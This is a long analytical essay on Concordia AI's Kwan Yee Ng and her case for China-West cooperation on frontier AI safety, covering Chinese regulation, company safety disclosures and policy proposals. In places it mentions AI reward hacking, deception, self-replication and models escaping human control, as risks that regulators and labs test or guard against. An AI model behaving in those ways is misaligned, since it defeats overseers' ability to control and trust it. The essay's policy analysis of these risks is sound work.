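# Kwan Yee Ng's views on cooperation and dialogue between China and the West on AI safety

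## Who Kwan Yee Ng is and what she has said in public

Kwan Yee Ng (吳君儀) works on international cooperation over the risks of artificial intelligence at Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that deals with AI safety and governance. Her job includes bringing Chinese and Western experts into the same discussions and explaining, mostly in English, what China's government, companies and scientists are doing about the dangers of AI. She thinks many people in the West misunderstand these efforts, and that this hinders cooperation both sides need.

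She has a bachelor's degree in international relations from the London School of Economics and a master's degree from Peking University, where she was a Yenching Scholar on a programme that brings graduate students from many countries to study China. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, before joining Concordia AI she was a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risks and closed in 2024. She then worked at Peking University's Institute for International and Strategic Studies with Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known scholars of relations with the United States. She had therefore spent time among both Western risk researchers and Chinese foreign-policy scholars before she took a job connecting such people.

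According to the same profile, she manages Concordia AI's engagement with the United Nations, with unofficial dialogues and with the AI safety summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. She also publishes research on AI safety in China. Her current title is a little uncertain. Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwan Yee NG* (2025) lists her as a senior program manager in April 2025. Reports from February and July 2026 list her under Concordia AI without a title, so she was evidently still there in July, perhaps in a different post. The Oxford initiative also lists her as a research affiliate.

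### Concordia AI

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI (安远AI). In October 2023, under the name Concordia Consulting, it published a survey of about 160 pages on the state of AI safety in China, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from that time. Tse shared the survey with other guests at Bletchley Park. The organisation advises on AI safety and governance in China, supports technical safety research there, and promotes international cooperation, which is Ng's area.

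In a short disclosure at the back of the second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) described Concordia AI as "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political group". They also reported consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said this work was unrelated to the report. They did not disclose the companies' names, the amounts paid, or who funds the rest of the budget.

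Concordia AI takes no government money, but it has ties to the Chinese state. It advises on policy in China and has served as deputy chief expert on a safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that in 2025 Concordia AI partnered with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab when the lab published its strategy for reducing risks from advanced models.

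These ties give the staff insight few Western researchers have. They host forums with Chinese scientists, read draft standards and laws in Chinese, and talk to people involved in them. They brief organisations such as Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution on what they learn.

The same access could also make them somewhat less candid. An organisation in Beijing that needs officials to keep talking to it and takes fees from Chinese companies has reason to soften its criticism of both. Concordia AI also has a less obvious incentive to find that China takes AI risk seriously, because that finding helps the case for cooperation, which the organisation exists partly to promote.

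Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of this shapes what Concordia AI publishes. The evidence suggests that it is frank about companies. Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote in 2024 that DeepSeek's new model lacked concrete safety measures, and that the payments company Ant Group's claims about its ethics staffing were difficult to verify. Concordia AI also runs a public website that plots the capability of 47 frontier models against their safety. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an American podcaster's account of a visit, cites the site as one of two sources that rank OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ahead of the Chinese ones on safety, and says that Concordia AI publishes this in Chinese and English "without apparent difficulty". The 2024 report does not only flatter the leadership, either. It reviews that year's Government Work Report and the public record of leaders' visits to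 AI laboratories, and finds "little focus on safety" in either.

Any gap is more likely to be in the subjects Concordia AI doesn't cover. The 2024 report excludes lethal autonomous weapons, with the stated aim of concentrating on non-military risks. That may be the only reason, as Western safety reports often exclude them too. But military AI is presumably also the subject a group in Beijing has the least freedom to write about, and anyone who wants to know how the Chinese armed forces think about AI will need other sources.

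### Frontier AI, anquan and the dialogue tracks

Ng and her colleagues use *frontier AI* to mean both the most capable general-purpose models and narrow models with dangerous abilities, such as some of those used in bioengineering. In 2024 they illustrated this with a chart that had generality on one axis and potential harm on the other. They placed GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 inside the frontier and GPT-3 just outside it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was also outside, as a narrow system with low risk. GPT-3.5 is no longer a frontier model in late 2026, but the definition still works because its general-purpose part covers whichever models are most capable at the time. *Frontier AI risks* are the severe harms such systems could do, chiefly through misuse for cyberattacks or weapons and through loss of human control.

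*Anquan* (安全) is harder to translate because it can mean both "safety", preventing harm from AI, and "security", protecting systems, data and content. When a Chinese text doesn't make clear which is meant, Zhou, Ng and Tse translate it as "AI safety/security". They aren't always consistent, however. What appears to be the same committee of the industry alliance is called the "Safety and Security Governance Committee" on one of their slides and the "AI Safety Governance Committee" on another.

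Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, said in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that policy documents and industry papers sometimes leave it unclear which sense of *anquan* they are using. A regulation can use the word throughout and deal only with forbidden chatbot answers and leaked data. Treating every use as a sign of worry about losing control of AI will therefore greatly overstate that worry.

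The last piece of vocabulary comes from diplomacy, where people sort international talks by who is in the room.

- In a Track 1 dialogue, officials speak for their governments. The American and Chinese governments held one on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024.
- A Track 2 dialogue has no serving officials. In a podcast from Brookings (2026), the host explained the term as talks between former officials and experts without a government affiliation. Scientists hold them too: the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio convened with others from October 2023, are an example that Ng's own report uses.
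- Track 1.5 lies in between, with officials who take part unofficially alongside outside experts. A meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 fits the description, although its organisers call it a scientific exchange. The report that came out of it, by Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, lists contributors from an Indian ministry, the British and Korean safety institutes, Alibaba, Anthropic and several universities, all of them in their individual capacities.

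### Her public record and whose voice it carries

What Ng has said in public under her own name is not much, and most of it dates from a period of eleven months.

- **15 December 2023.** Ng spoke at the University of Hong Kong's *Regulating Generative Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023), on a panel about international cooperation and standard-setting. Tse sat on it too, with an AI governance expert from Huawei and a law professor from Kyoto University. The organisers asked the panel what China wants from global AI governance and how cooperation could really come about. The university published the programme and no transcript, so the event is evidence of her subject and of nothing she argued.
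- **17 January 2024.** Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine in Shanghai, quoted her in a feature on Chinese worries about AI. The quotations are her own words. They amount to a few sentences, among them: "Probably the most important next step is concrete action to mitigate risks." The rest of the article belongs to the magazine and the other people it interviewed.
- **February 2024.** Jason Zhou, a research manager at Concordia AI, wrote an opinion article with Ng and Tse, The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*. It is the fullest statement of the case for cooperation that carries her name, with proposals for what the two sides should do. It is a joint text throughout, and "we" is the only first person in it.
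- **9 May 2024.** Ng and Tse were guests on an hour-long podcast, Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), with the ethicist Wendell Wallach as host. In her opening answer, and in her own words, she objected to "influential voices" who treat AI as a zero-sum competition, one in which any gain for China is a loss for the West.
- **14 May 2024.** Zhou, Ng and Tse published the second edition of the survey, 107 slides long, on the day of the Geneva talks. This too is a joint text, and the recommendations in it appear as Concordia AI's.
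- **24 October 2024.** FAR.AI, an American research organisation for AI safety, posted a short talk by Ng, which is the longest piece of hers with no co-author. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, went through the country's AI rules from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The voice is hers, but she told the audience at the start that the material came from Concordia AI's report.

The Carnegie Council introduces the podcast episode with the claim that AI safety and governance are "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated". This is very close to what Ng thinks and could easily be mistaken for a quote from her, but the Council wrote it. Her own opening answer was more careful. She first asked how much China actually cares about these risks and whether it will act on them, and then answered.

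After October 2024 her name appears only on collective work. She was the fourth of sixteen authors on *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), which considers what follows if AI safety benefits every country at once. She was in the writing group for the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which includes a disclaimer that the text need not represent the views of any individual writer. She was also a writing coordinator and secretariat member for the Singapore report of July 2026, which involved organising as much as writing. These credits show that governments and leading scientists trust her with the drafting, but they are poor evidence of her own views.

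Concordia AI has continued to comment on events, but under the names of Ng's colleagues. Wagner and Lindblad analysed the new official dialogue on AI that China and the United States launched in May 2026 for the organisation's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. They also covered the aftermath of the summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump that autumn. Ng probably agrees with her colleagues on most of this, but everything she is known to have argued herself is more than two years old. It dates from when the two countries were about to hold their first official talks on AI, or had held only one round.

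It is reasonable to treat the article Ng wrote with Zhou and Tse as a fair guide to her own views, because it repeats some of what she said in Sixth Tone a month earlier. There she saw a "great window of opportunity" for leading Chinese and American AI developers and safety experts to talk to each other. The joint article used "window of opportunity" twice, about global efforts to reduce AI risks, and both pieces call for concrete action. These overlaps can't show which of the three wrote a given line, or whether the phrase was already common among their colleagues.

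Her overall argument is that Chinese regulators, scientists and companies have already begun to work on the dangers of AI, although influential people in the West describe AI as a zero-sum race against a China that does not care about them. The gravest dangers, the misuse of frontier AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons and the loss of human control over it, threaten every country, and no country can deal with them alone. China and Western governments should therefore go beyond declaring that the risks exist and agree on joint measures to reduce them while relations still allow it. The beginning and end of this argument come from her own statements, and much of the middle comes from the joint article.

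## Whether China takes AI risk seriously

Ng rejects the view that China "does not care or is unlikely to act to reduce AI risks", which she attributed to unnamed commentators on the Carnegie Council podcast, *The State of AI Safety in China*. People who hold this view often argue that Western restraint is pointless because, if Chinese companies will build dangerous systems anyway, an American company that slows down loses its lead without making anyone safer. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, calls this America's favourite "but-China" argument.

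A country can worry a great deal about AI risk and do very little about it. Saying that China takes the risk seriously could mean that Chinese experts worry about frontier AI, that the country's leaders say they do, that the law requires anyone to act, or that the companies building the models behave differently as a result. The evidence that experts worry was already good when Ng made her case in 2024, and the leaders' statements have become much stronger since then. The law and the companies have moved more slowly, and her opponents still have a reasonable argument about those two.

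### Experts and the public

Most of the numbers on Chinese experts come from Concordia AI. For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, its staff collected papers and preprints on frontier AI safety that were released between April 2023 and May 2024 and had substantial contributions from Chinese authors. They included only work on large models or on AI models for scientific research. They found an average of six papers a month in the first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the next six. The most common subject was alignment, which here means getting models to behave as people intend. Few papers were about explaining what goes on inside the models.

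Zhou, Ng and Tse also identified the main research groups behind this work. They took the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the people who guided it, and counted a group as "key" if one of those people had at least three papers in the set. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities. The 2023 edition had listed 13, but with a much lower bar for inclusion. At eight of the 11, a leading safety researcher had won or been up for a major conference award, or was among the top 2% of scientists in the field by citations. Zhou, Ng and Tse took this as a sign that the research would be good, but conceded that such measures are incomplete and lag behind.

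The number of safety papers shows that a sizeable group of capable people in China had chosen to work on these problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody there cares. The increase may not reflect growing concern, though, because research on large models boomed everywhere after ChatGPT and the number would probably have grown anyway. The count also doesn't show what share of Chinese AI research deals with safety, and a paper on watermarking counts as much as one on models that seek power.

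According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear*, the 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Wagner and Lindblad announced that edition on 14 July 2026, and its findings are Concordia AI's, not Ng's. The article also cites an essay by Nick Corvino, who wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Nearly all of this work therefore depends on universities, companies and state-backed laboratories.

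Gao Wen, a computer scientist who briefed Xi Jinping on AI in 2018, wrote in party newspapers in late 2023 that artificial general intelligence could lead to human extinction. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave the UN Security Council a similar warning in 2023. Others are more sceptical. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that such systems might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

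Almost nothing is known about what the Chinese public thinks of AI risk. For their 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse found one relevant new poll, by the state-backed news outlet The Paper. In it, 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35. The pollsters didn't define "loss of control" or ask how people weighed AI's dangers against its benefits. Zhou, Ng and Tse said that the poll clarified nothing.

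### The leadership

In May 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse saw little focus on frontier safety among China's top leaders, with some exceptions. Premier Li Qiang had spoken at Davos of red lines that AI must not cross, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had spoken of the need for human control. But the minister of science and technology, Yin Hejun, had written an essay endorsing the slogan "development is the greatest security".

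In July 2024 the Communist Party held its Third Plenum, one of the meetings at which it sets the country's overall direction. In a talk for FAR.AI that October, Ng explained that the plenum's resolution proposed oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, and that the official study materials, with Xi among the editors, called for forward-looking prevention. She called it "one of the strongest public signals we've seen" of concern among top leaders. The study materials make it less likely that the Party was thinking only about censorship, a possible reading because the Chinese word for safety also means security. They put AI alongside biological security and natural disasters, and according to Ng they mentioned the AI safety summits with approval.

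Ng added that it was not yet clear how the Party would carry this out. Many observers expected a Chinese AI safety institute that would test advanced models, as the British one does. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's "self-described counterpart" to the institutes abroad. Those involved include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. The association's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

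But AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that the institute had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It is a network of existing bodies with its address at Tsinghua University, and its main job is to represent China in discussions abroad. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* recounts that in July 2025 the institute hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI gathering. This work is useful, but it falls well short of the oversight system the Third Plenum had proposed.

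The leaders' language changed again in 2026, when Xi attended the same conference for the first time. On 17 July he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI that collected statements showing Chinese willingness to cooperate, and so naturally leaves out evidence to the contrary. The summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes both Xi's remarks on safety and his praise for a smart-economy sector worth at least a trillion yuan. Still, the head of state spoke about AI escaping human control at the industry's biggest event, and Ng's side had no comparable statement to cite in May 2024.

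It is less clear what he wants to do about it. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists, one contributor thought the speech might lead to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, expects control to come first. Channing Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, argues that Chinese officials mostly worry that AI will weaken the Party's hold on information and social order. Her best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which lists six kinds of AI risk, starting with hostile forces that use fake audio and video to stir up unrest. Lee accepts that China has people who work on frontier risks, but says they have far less authority than the security and industrial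 bureaucracies.

This is a good description of who has power in Beijing, but a government preoccupied with control won't necessarily ignore the loss of it. As Thorbecke argues, the Party has little reason to tolerate autonomous machines that might threaten its own power.

When American AI leaders called for slower frontier development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee's article. This is more awkward for Ng's side, since the critics are right that Beijing has not offered to join a slowdown. If restraint instead means testing models and adding safeguards before release, Chinese leaders' statements count against the critics, but the question is then whether anyone in China is required to take these steps.

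### What the rules require

Most of Ng's FAR.AI talk was about whether China takes AI risk seriously. She started with China's binding rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. Most of these rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. She said the regulators had so far concentrated on social stability and data security.

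These rules require developers to enter their models in the government's algorithm registry and include a safety self-assessment in the filing. At least 117 generative AI products and more than 900 deepfake algorithms had been registered by the spring of 2024. Ng argued that the registry and self-assessments "could be oriented towards more frontier types of risks if regulators become ...". If regulators started to worry that AI might help someone develop a biological weapon, for example, they could plausibly tell developers to cover that risk in the self-assessment.

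A lot depends on whether Chinese regulators become concerned about frontier risks. Ng was describing what they could do, and people who quote her as saying that China already regulates these risks have misread her. Even after regulators become concerned, someone has to write tests that detect the danger and check the answers that companies give about their own products. The registry is also for services, so a dangerous model that a company uses only internally might never appear in it. Ng's argument still has some merit, because a government that already makes every developer fill in a safety form can add a question much faster than one that has to set up a system from nothing.

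Ng then turned to a February 2024 technical document from TC260, an official cybersecurity standards committee, which the self-assessments largely follow. Its requirements on content were very exact. For example, developers must check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96% of those samples must comply. On long-term risks, it only advised developers to pay close attention, naming deception, self-replication, self-modification and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical weapons. Ng pointed out that there were no concrete tests for any of these. In May 2024 the committee drafted a national standard from the document and left the long-term risks out. In September, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* also reported, the committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that included frontier risks. Ng concluded that this "could be some indication" of how standards bodies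 were thinking.

TC260 has revised the framework every year since. It isn't binding, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the second version might preview technical standards and possibly regulation. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) describes AI in its preface as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether its development will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, though the introduction to the principles makes innovation and development the first priority. Thorbecke writes that version 3.0 "explicitly adds" loss-of-control risks. This overstates the change, since Ng was already quoting the first version on uncontrollable AI in 2024.

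The first half of Ng's condition now looks more or less met. Wagner and Lindblad reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, the latter being Ng's example. The second half does not seem to have been met, as there is no clear sign that regulators have added a test for biological weapons or loss of control to the compulsory self-assessment.

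The evidence from standards work under way in 2026 is mixed. Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a new working group on AI safety, and at its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. One of his deputies comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led safety benchmark meant for data leaks and hallucinations. Legislation has been slower. In her talk, Ng mentioned a senior official of the national legislature who preferred to apply existing rules flexibly and try out local policies before passing a national AI law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that a later revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements. Officials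 have recently announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI, so this may change.

Some critics object to the whole system. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) warns that the authorities increasingly write political requirements into the technical standards for generative AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks, but calls key parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Ng didn't claim otherwise. She argued that the tools exist, and a registry built for censorship could still catch a model that helps with bioweapons. But the objection exposes a drawback she left out of her talk. If regulators extend the self-assessments to frontier risks, they will strengthen the same system that decides what a chatbot may say about Chinese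 politics.

### What the companies do

In 2024, companies provided the weakest evidence that China takes these risks seriously. The 2023 edition had described Chinese laboratories as largely passive about frontier risks. A year later, Zhou, Ng and Tse reviewed three more developers' safety disclosures for new models. They found efforts to make the models follow users' intentions and avoid toxic content, but no tests for more serious dangers. Zhipu's definition of safety covered harmful, toxic and controversial content. Shanghai AI Lab said it had reduced reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers wanted, but did not say how it had measured this.

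At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a similar domestic pledge through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Companies renewed it in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks but without DeepSeek. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and described compliance elsewhere as "patchy".

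China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm found published safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine had results available by launch day.

That percentage probably makes the companies look a little worse than they are. The count goes back to 2021, when few models anywhere could do much harm, and a developer may have good reason not to write a safety report for every minor release. Companies may also test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does. But private tests don't help a foreign government decide whether to trust Chinese developers, and nine sets of results in time for launch is still very few for 857 models.

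Lee offers a plausible explanation. Chinese developers' greatest fear from regulators is trouble over politically sensitive content, which can put their future business at risk. It is hard for them to prioritize a catastrophe that might happen in several years when complying with content rules already takes so much attention. If she is right, companies will do more about frontier risks when regulators ask about them, so the missing half of Ng's condition matters a good deal.

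In the autumn of 2026 several Chinese companies took steps on AI safety. Tencent published an 81-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. It included outside evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke says was a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had outsiders test whether V4 Pro might escape human control. Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber skills, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights (the files that let anyone run the model) in stages. Ng's opponents could not have dismissed these steps as diplomacy, because they took time or money or reduced performance. But they cover only a few models over a few weeks. Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship and has kept a more powerful version closed, though it may have kept that version closed as much for profit as for safety.

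## Why rivals should cooperate, and on what

A Western government could accept that China worries about AI and still refuse to work with it, because China is a rival and AI is one of the main things the two sides compete over. In February 2024 Zhou, Ng and Tse tried to show in The Diplomat why the rivalry shouldn't settle the matter. Put in order, their joint argument goes like this:

1. Frontier AI threatens every country, through misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons and through loss of control.
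2. Countries can deal with them only by working together.
3. China is a leading AI power with a lot of influence in international governance, so it must be part of the discussion.
4. China has the "desire, foundation, and expertise" to take part.
5. The meetings planned for 2024 offered a window of opportunity.

They concluded that China and Western countries should use those meetings to agree on joint measures.

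China's expertise is the easiest part of this argument to accept. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author. Chinese leaders' speeches show a desire to take part more clearly than Chinese companies' actions do.

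The claim about 2024 has held up least well. The title of a Brookings briefing for a forum on AI cooperation, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), suggests that the outlook was gloomier by July 2026. Two months earlier, though, Donald Trump had said that he and Xi Jinping "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (Wong, 2026, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*). The window explains only why the three writers thought the matter was urgent. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on the year, because if the dangers were shared in 2024, they still are.

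### Whether the threat is shared

Zhou, Ng and Tse called the dangers of frontier AI "a prototypical shared threat". A threat is fully shared if both governments would lose from it and neither wants to keep the means of causing it. Some of their examples fit this description much better than others.

Bioterrorism is the strongest case for cooperation. An engineered disease would cross borders, and neither government wants a terrorist group to have an AI model that helps make one. In September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, urged the UN Security Council to cooperate against the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, according to Concordia AI. Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, wants the two governments to work together to track and neutralise dangerous AI agents from such groups.

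The burden of prevention is shared less evenly. Anyone can download an open-weight model and try to strip out its safeguards, so keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists may mean restricting such models. Chinese companies make the best ones. Some Chinese experts would accept some restraint. Concordia AI describes an article in *Science* in which legal scholars, with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek, suggested "a more cautious approach" to open frontier models because of possible extreme misuse. The United States hasn't settled the question either. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it.

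People who take the zero-sum view can agree that a system nobody controls would threaten the country that built it too, and still want to race. Loss of control may therefore not be the stronger case for cooperation that it first seems. The article's main example of the zero-sum view is Mark Esper, a former US defense secretary, who sees an "existential" AI race between the two countries.

Blomquist, Ng and colleagues describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state fears that if it spends heavily on safety, its rival will spend on military or economic advantage instead. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had put safety first. The incentives change if leaders believe that racing would probably end in loss of control. Winning would then bring no benefit, and each side would prefer restraint if it trusted the other to do the same.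 Dialogue can help much more in that situation than in a true prisoner's dilemma, where even a trusted rival has a reason to cheat.

The disagreement between Ng and someone like Esper is therefore largely about how likely loss of control is, and who would cause it. Someone can agree that it would be a disaster for everyone but think it very unlikely, or think that American developers would avoid it and Chinese ones wouldn't. Zhou, Ng and Tse gave no probability for it. They answered the zero-sum view by pointing to safety work in China. That is a good reply to people who say China doesn't care about safety, but it doesn't address the belief that whichever country builds advanced AI first will dominate the other.

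In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview with Tse, the host doubted that China is in an all-out AI race. He suggested that a country in such a race would have bought every chip it could get, whereas China had turned down Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration made them available. This is rather weak evidence, because China also wants its own chip industry, and a government might refuse foreign chips now to compete better later.

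Cyberattack tools are the hardest case for the article's argument. Both governments want to be able to break into other countries' networks, and a model that finds flaws in software is useful for both attack and defence. They share an interest in keeping such tools away from criminals, and they might also want to avoid misreading each other. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, warned in an interview summarised by Concordia AI that uncertainty about technology could make strategic misjudgments worse and lead to a confrontation nobody could control. But the two governments won't regard the tools themselves as a common enemy. Zhou, Ng and Tse listed cyberattacks alongside biological weapons without asking who would carry them out, and Ng has not publicly answered the objection that states want some of these dangerous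 abilities for themselves.

### Whether countries can act alone

The article's strongest claim, that "working together is the only way to ensure safe AI", is overstated if taken literally. A government can make its own companies test their models, guard the weights against theft and fix the software that runs its hospitals, all without foreign cooperation.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a country can achieve by reducing only its own risk. Suppose the United States and China each have an independent 10% chance of causing a global AI catastrophe over some period. The chance that at least one of them does so is 19%. If the United States halves its own risk and China does nothing, the total falls to 14.5%, a worthwhile reduction. Even if the United States could do the impossible and make its AI perfectly safe, the 10% risk from China would remain. If both countries halve their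 risk, the total falls to about the same level, just under 10%.

The chances aren't really independent. A safety technique that an American laboratory publishes may make Chinese models safer too. But if one country slows down and the other speeds up to overtake it, some of the benefit disappears.

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three kinds of public good. Some safety work is "single best-shot", as when one team discovers a better way to verify what a model will do and everyone can use it. Some is "weakest link", because careless development in any country can endanger all the others, much as an outbreak in one place can become a pandemic. The rest depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, for instance when countries write common standards so that developers can't move to wherever the rules are lightest. A rich country can supply a best shot by itself, but weakest-link problems require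 joint action.

The same paper says great powers may form a "privileged group", an economics term for actors with enough resources and self-interest to provide a public good whatever others do. A state could set strict standards for its own reasons and benefit the whole world. The paper adds that states acting separately may still push each other into a race, and that negotiating an international agreement on something a single organisation could do alone would waste time. This position is more careful than the one in The Diplomat a year earlier, but that may not mean Ng herself became more cautious, since the paper warns that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every point. One version of the premise still holds, namely that each country can reduce the risk alone but can't get it very low without the others.

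### How much China matters

Zhou, Ng and Tse assumed in 2024 that China was a leading AI power, and the evidence for this is stronger now. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

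The gap to the best systems may be longer than three months, since, as Raschka notes, laboratories could have reached these scores earlier with private models. The comparison also leaves out Chinese models with closed weights. Still, a Western safety agreement without China would exclude developers who are probably months, not years, behind the frontier, and no government can recall a model's weights once those developers have published them.

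The same figure also supports the "but-China" argument, since the United States might lose its lead if it paused for four months. But that would happen only if China continued during the pause, so the figure is a reason not to pause alone.

The US government is trying to widen the gap. In November, BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. Data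 centres that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

If the rule works, China may matter less at the frontier in a few years, which would somewhat weaken the case for including it. Until then, the rule mainly makes cooperation more awkward, because American officials would be asking China to talk openly about its most advanced models while trying to limit the computing power available to build them. The two policies can coexist, since the United States negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union while restricting its access to technology. Ng has not said publicly how she would combine them under the new rule.

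### The four proposals

Zhou, Ng and Tse's first goal for the 2024 meetings was agreement on joint measures against frontier risks. Nearly all their examples are questions. Which safety standards should be international, and which can each country choose? What are the benefits and risks of open-sourcing frontier models, and how should governments handle them? Can developers agree on when they should slow down or pause? How should any new international institutions work? These are sensible questions, but a pause agreement needs a trigger and a way to check that the other side has stopped. Ng has not publicly proposed either.

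New institutions face the most direct political obstacle. At the Security Council meeting where Ma spoke, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". China, by contrast, wants the UN to play the central role, as Concordia AI noted when it reported his remarks. A powerful world body for AI therefore seems out of reach for now. Kratsios's objection does not rule out more modest arrangements, such as two governments adopting the same safety test and each applying it at home. Ng has not publicly responded to him, and the joint article did not specify what form any institution should take.

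The second proposal, to share ideas about domestic rules, is much less demanding, because neither side has to trust the other very much and each can ignore what it learns. Zhou, Ng and Tse pointed out that two American senators had proposed a national oversight body, licensing and compulsory reports of safety incidents, and that Chinese experts had put similar provisions into a draft AI law. Governments could compare how such policies work in practice, along with outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They suggested that more ambitious governments could copy Singapore and the United States, which had mapped their approaches to AI governance against each other.

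For technical safety research, they proposed academic exchanges and an agreement between laboratories or governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and governance. The figure came from statements by leading scientists. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University signed one of those statements, according to Sixth Tone, while two prominent people in Chinese industry preferred lower targets. Lee Kai-Fu suggested committing a fifth of researchers, and Zhang Ya-Qin suggested a tenth of capital.

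A spending target is hard to check because work that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product. A company could relabel much of its ordinary research as safety and meet a one-third target without changing what it does. Blomquist and colleagues warn about this kind of "safety-washing". A target would mean more if the parties first agreed on what counts as safety research, a question Zhou, Ng and Tse didn't discuss.

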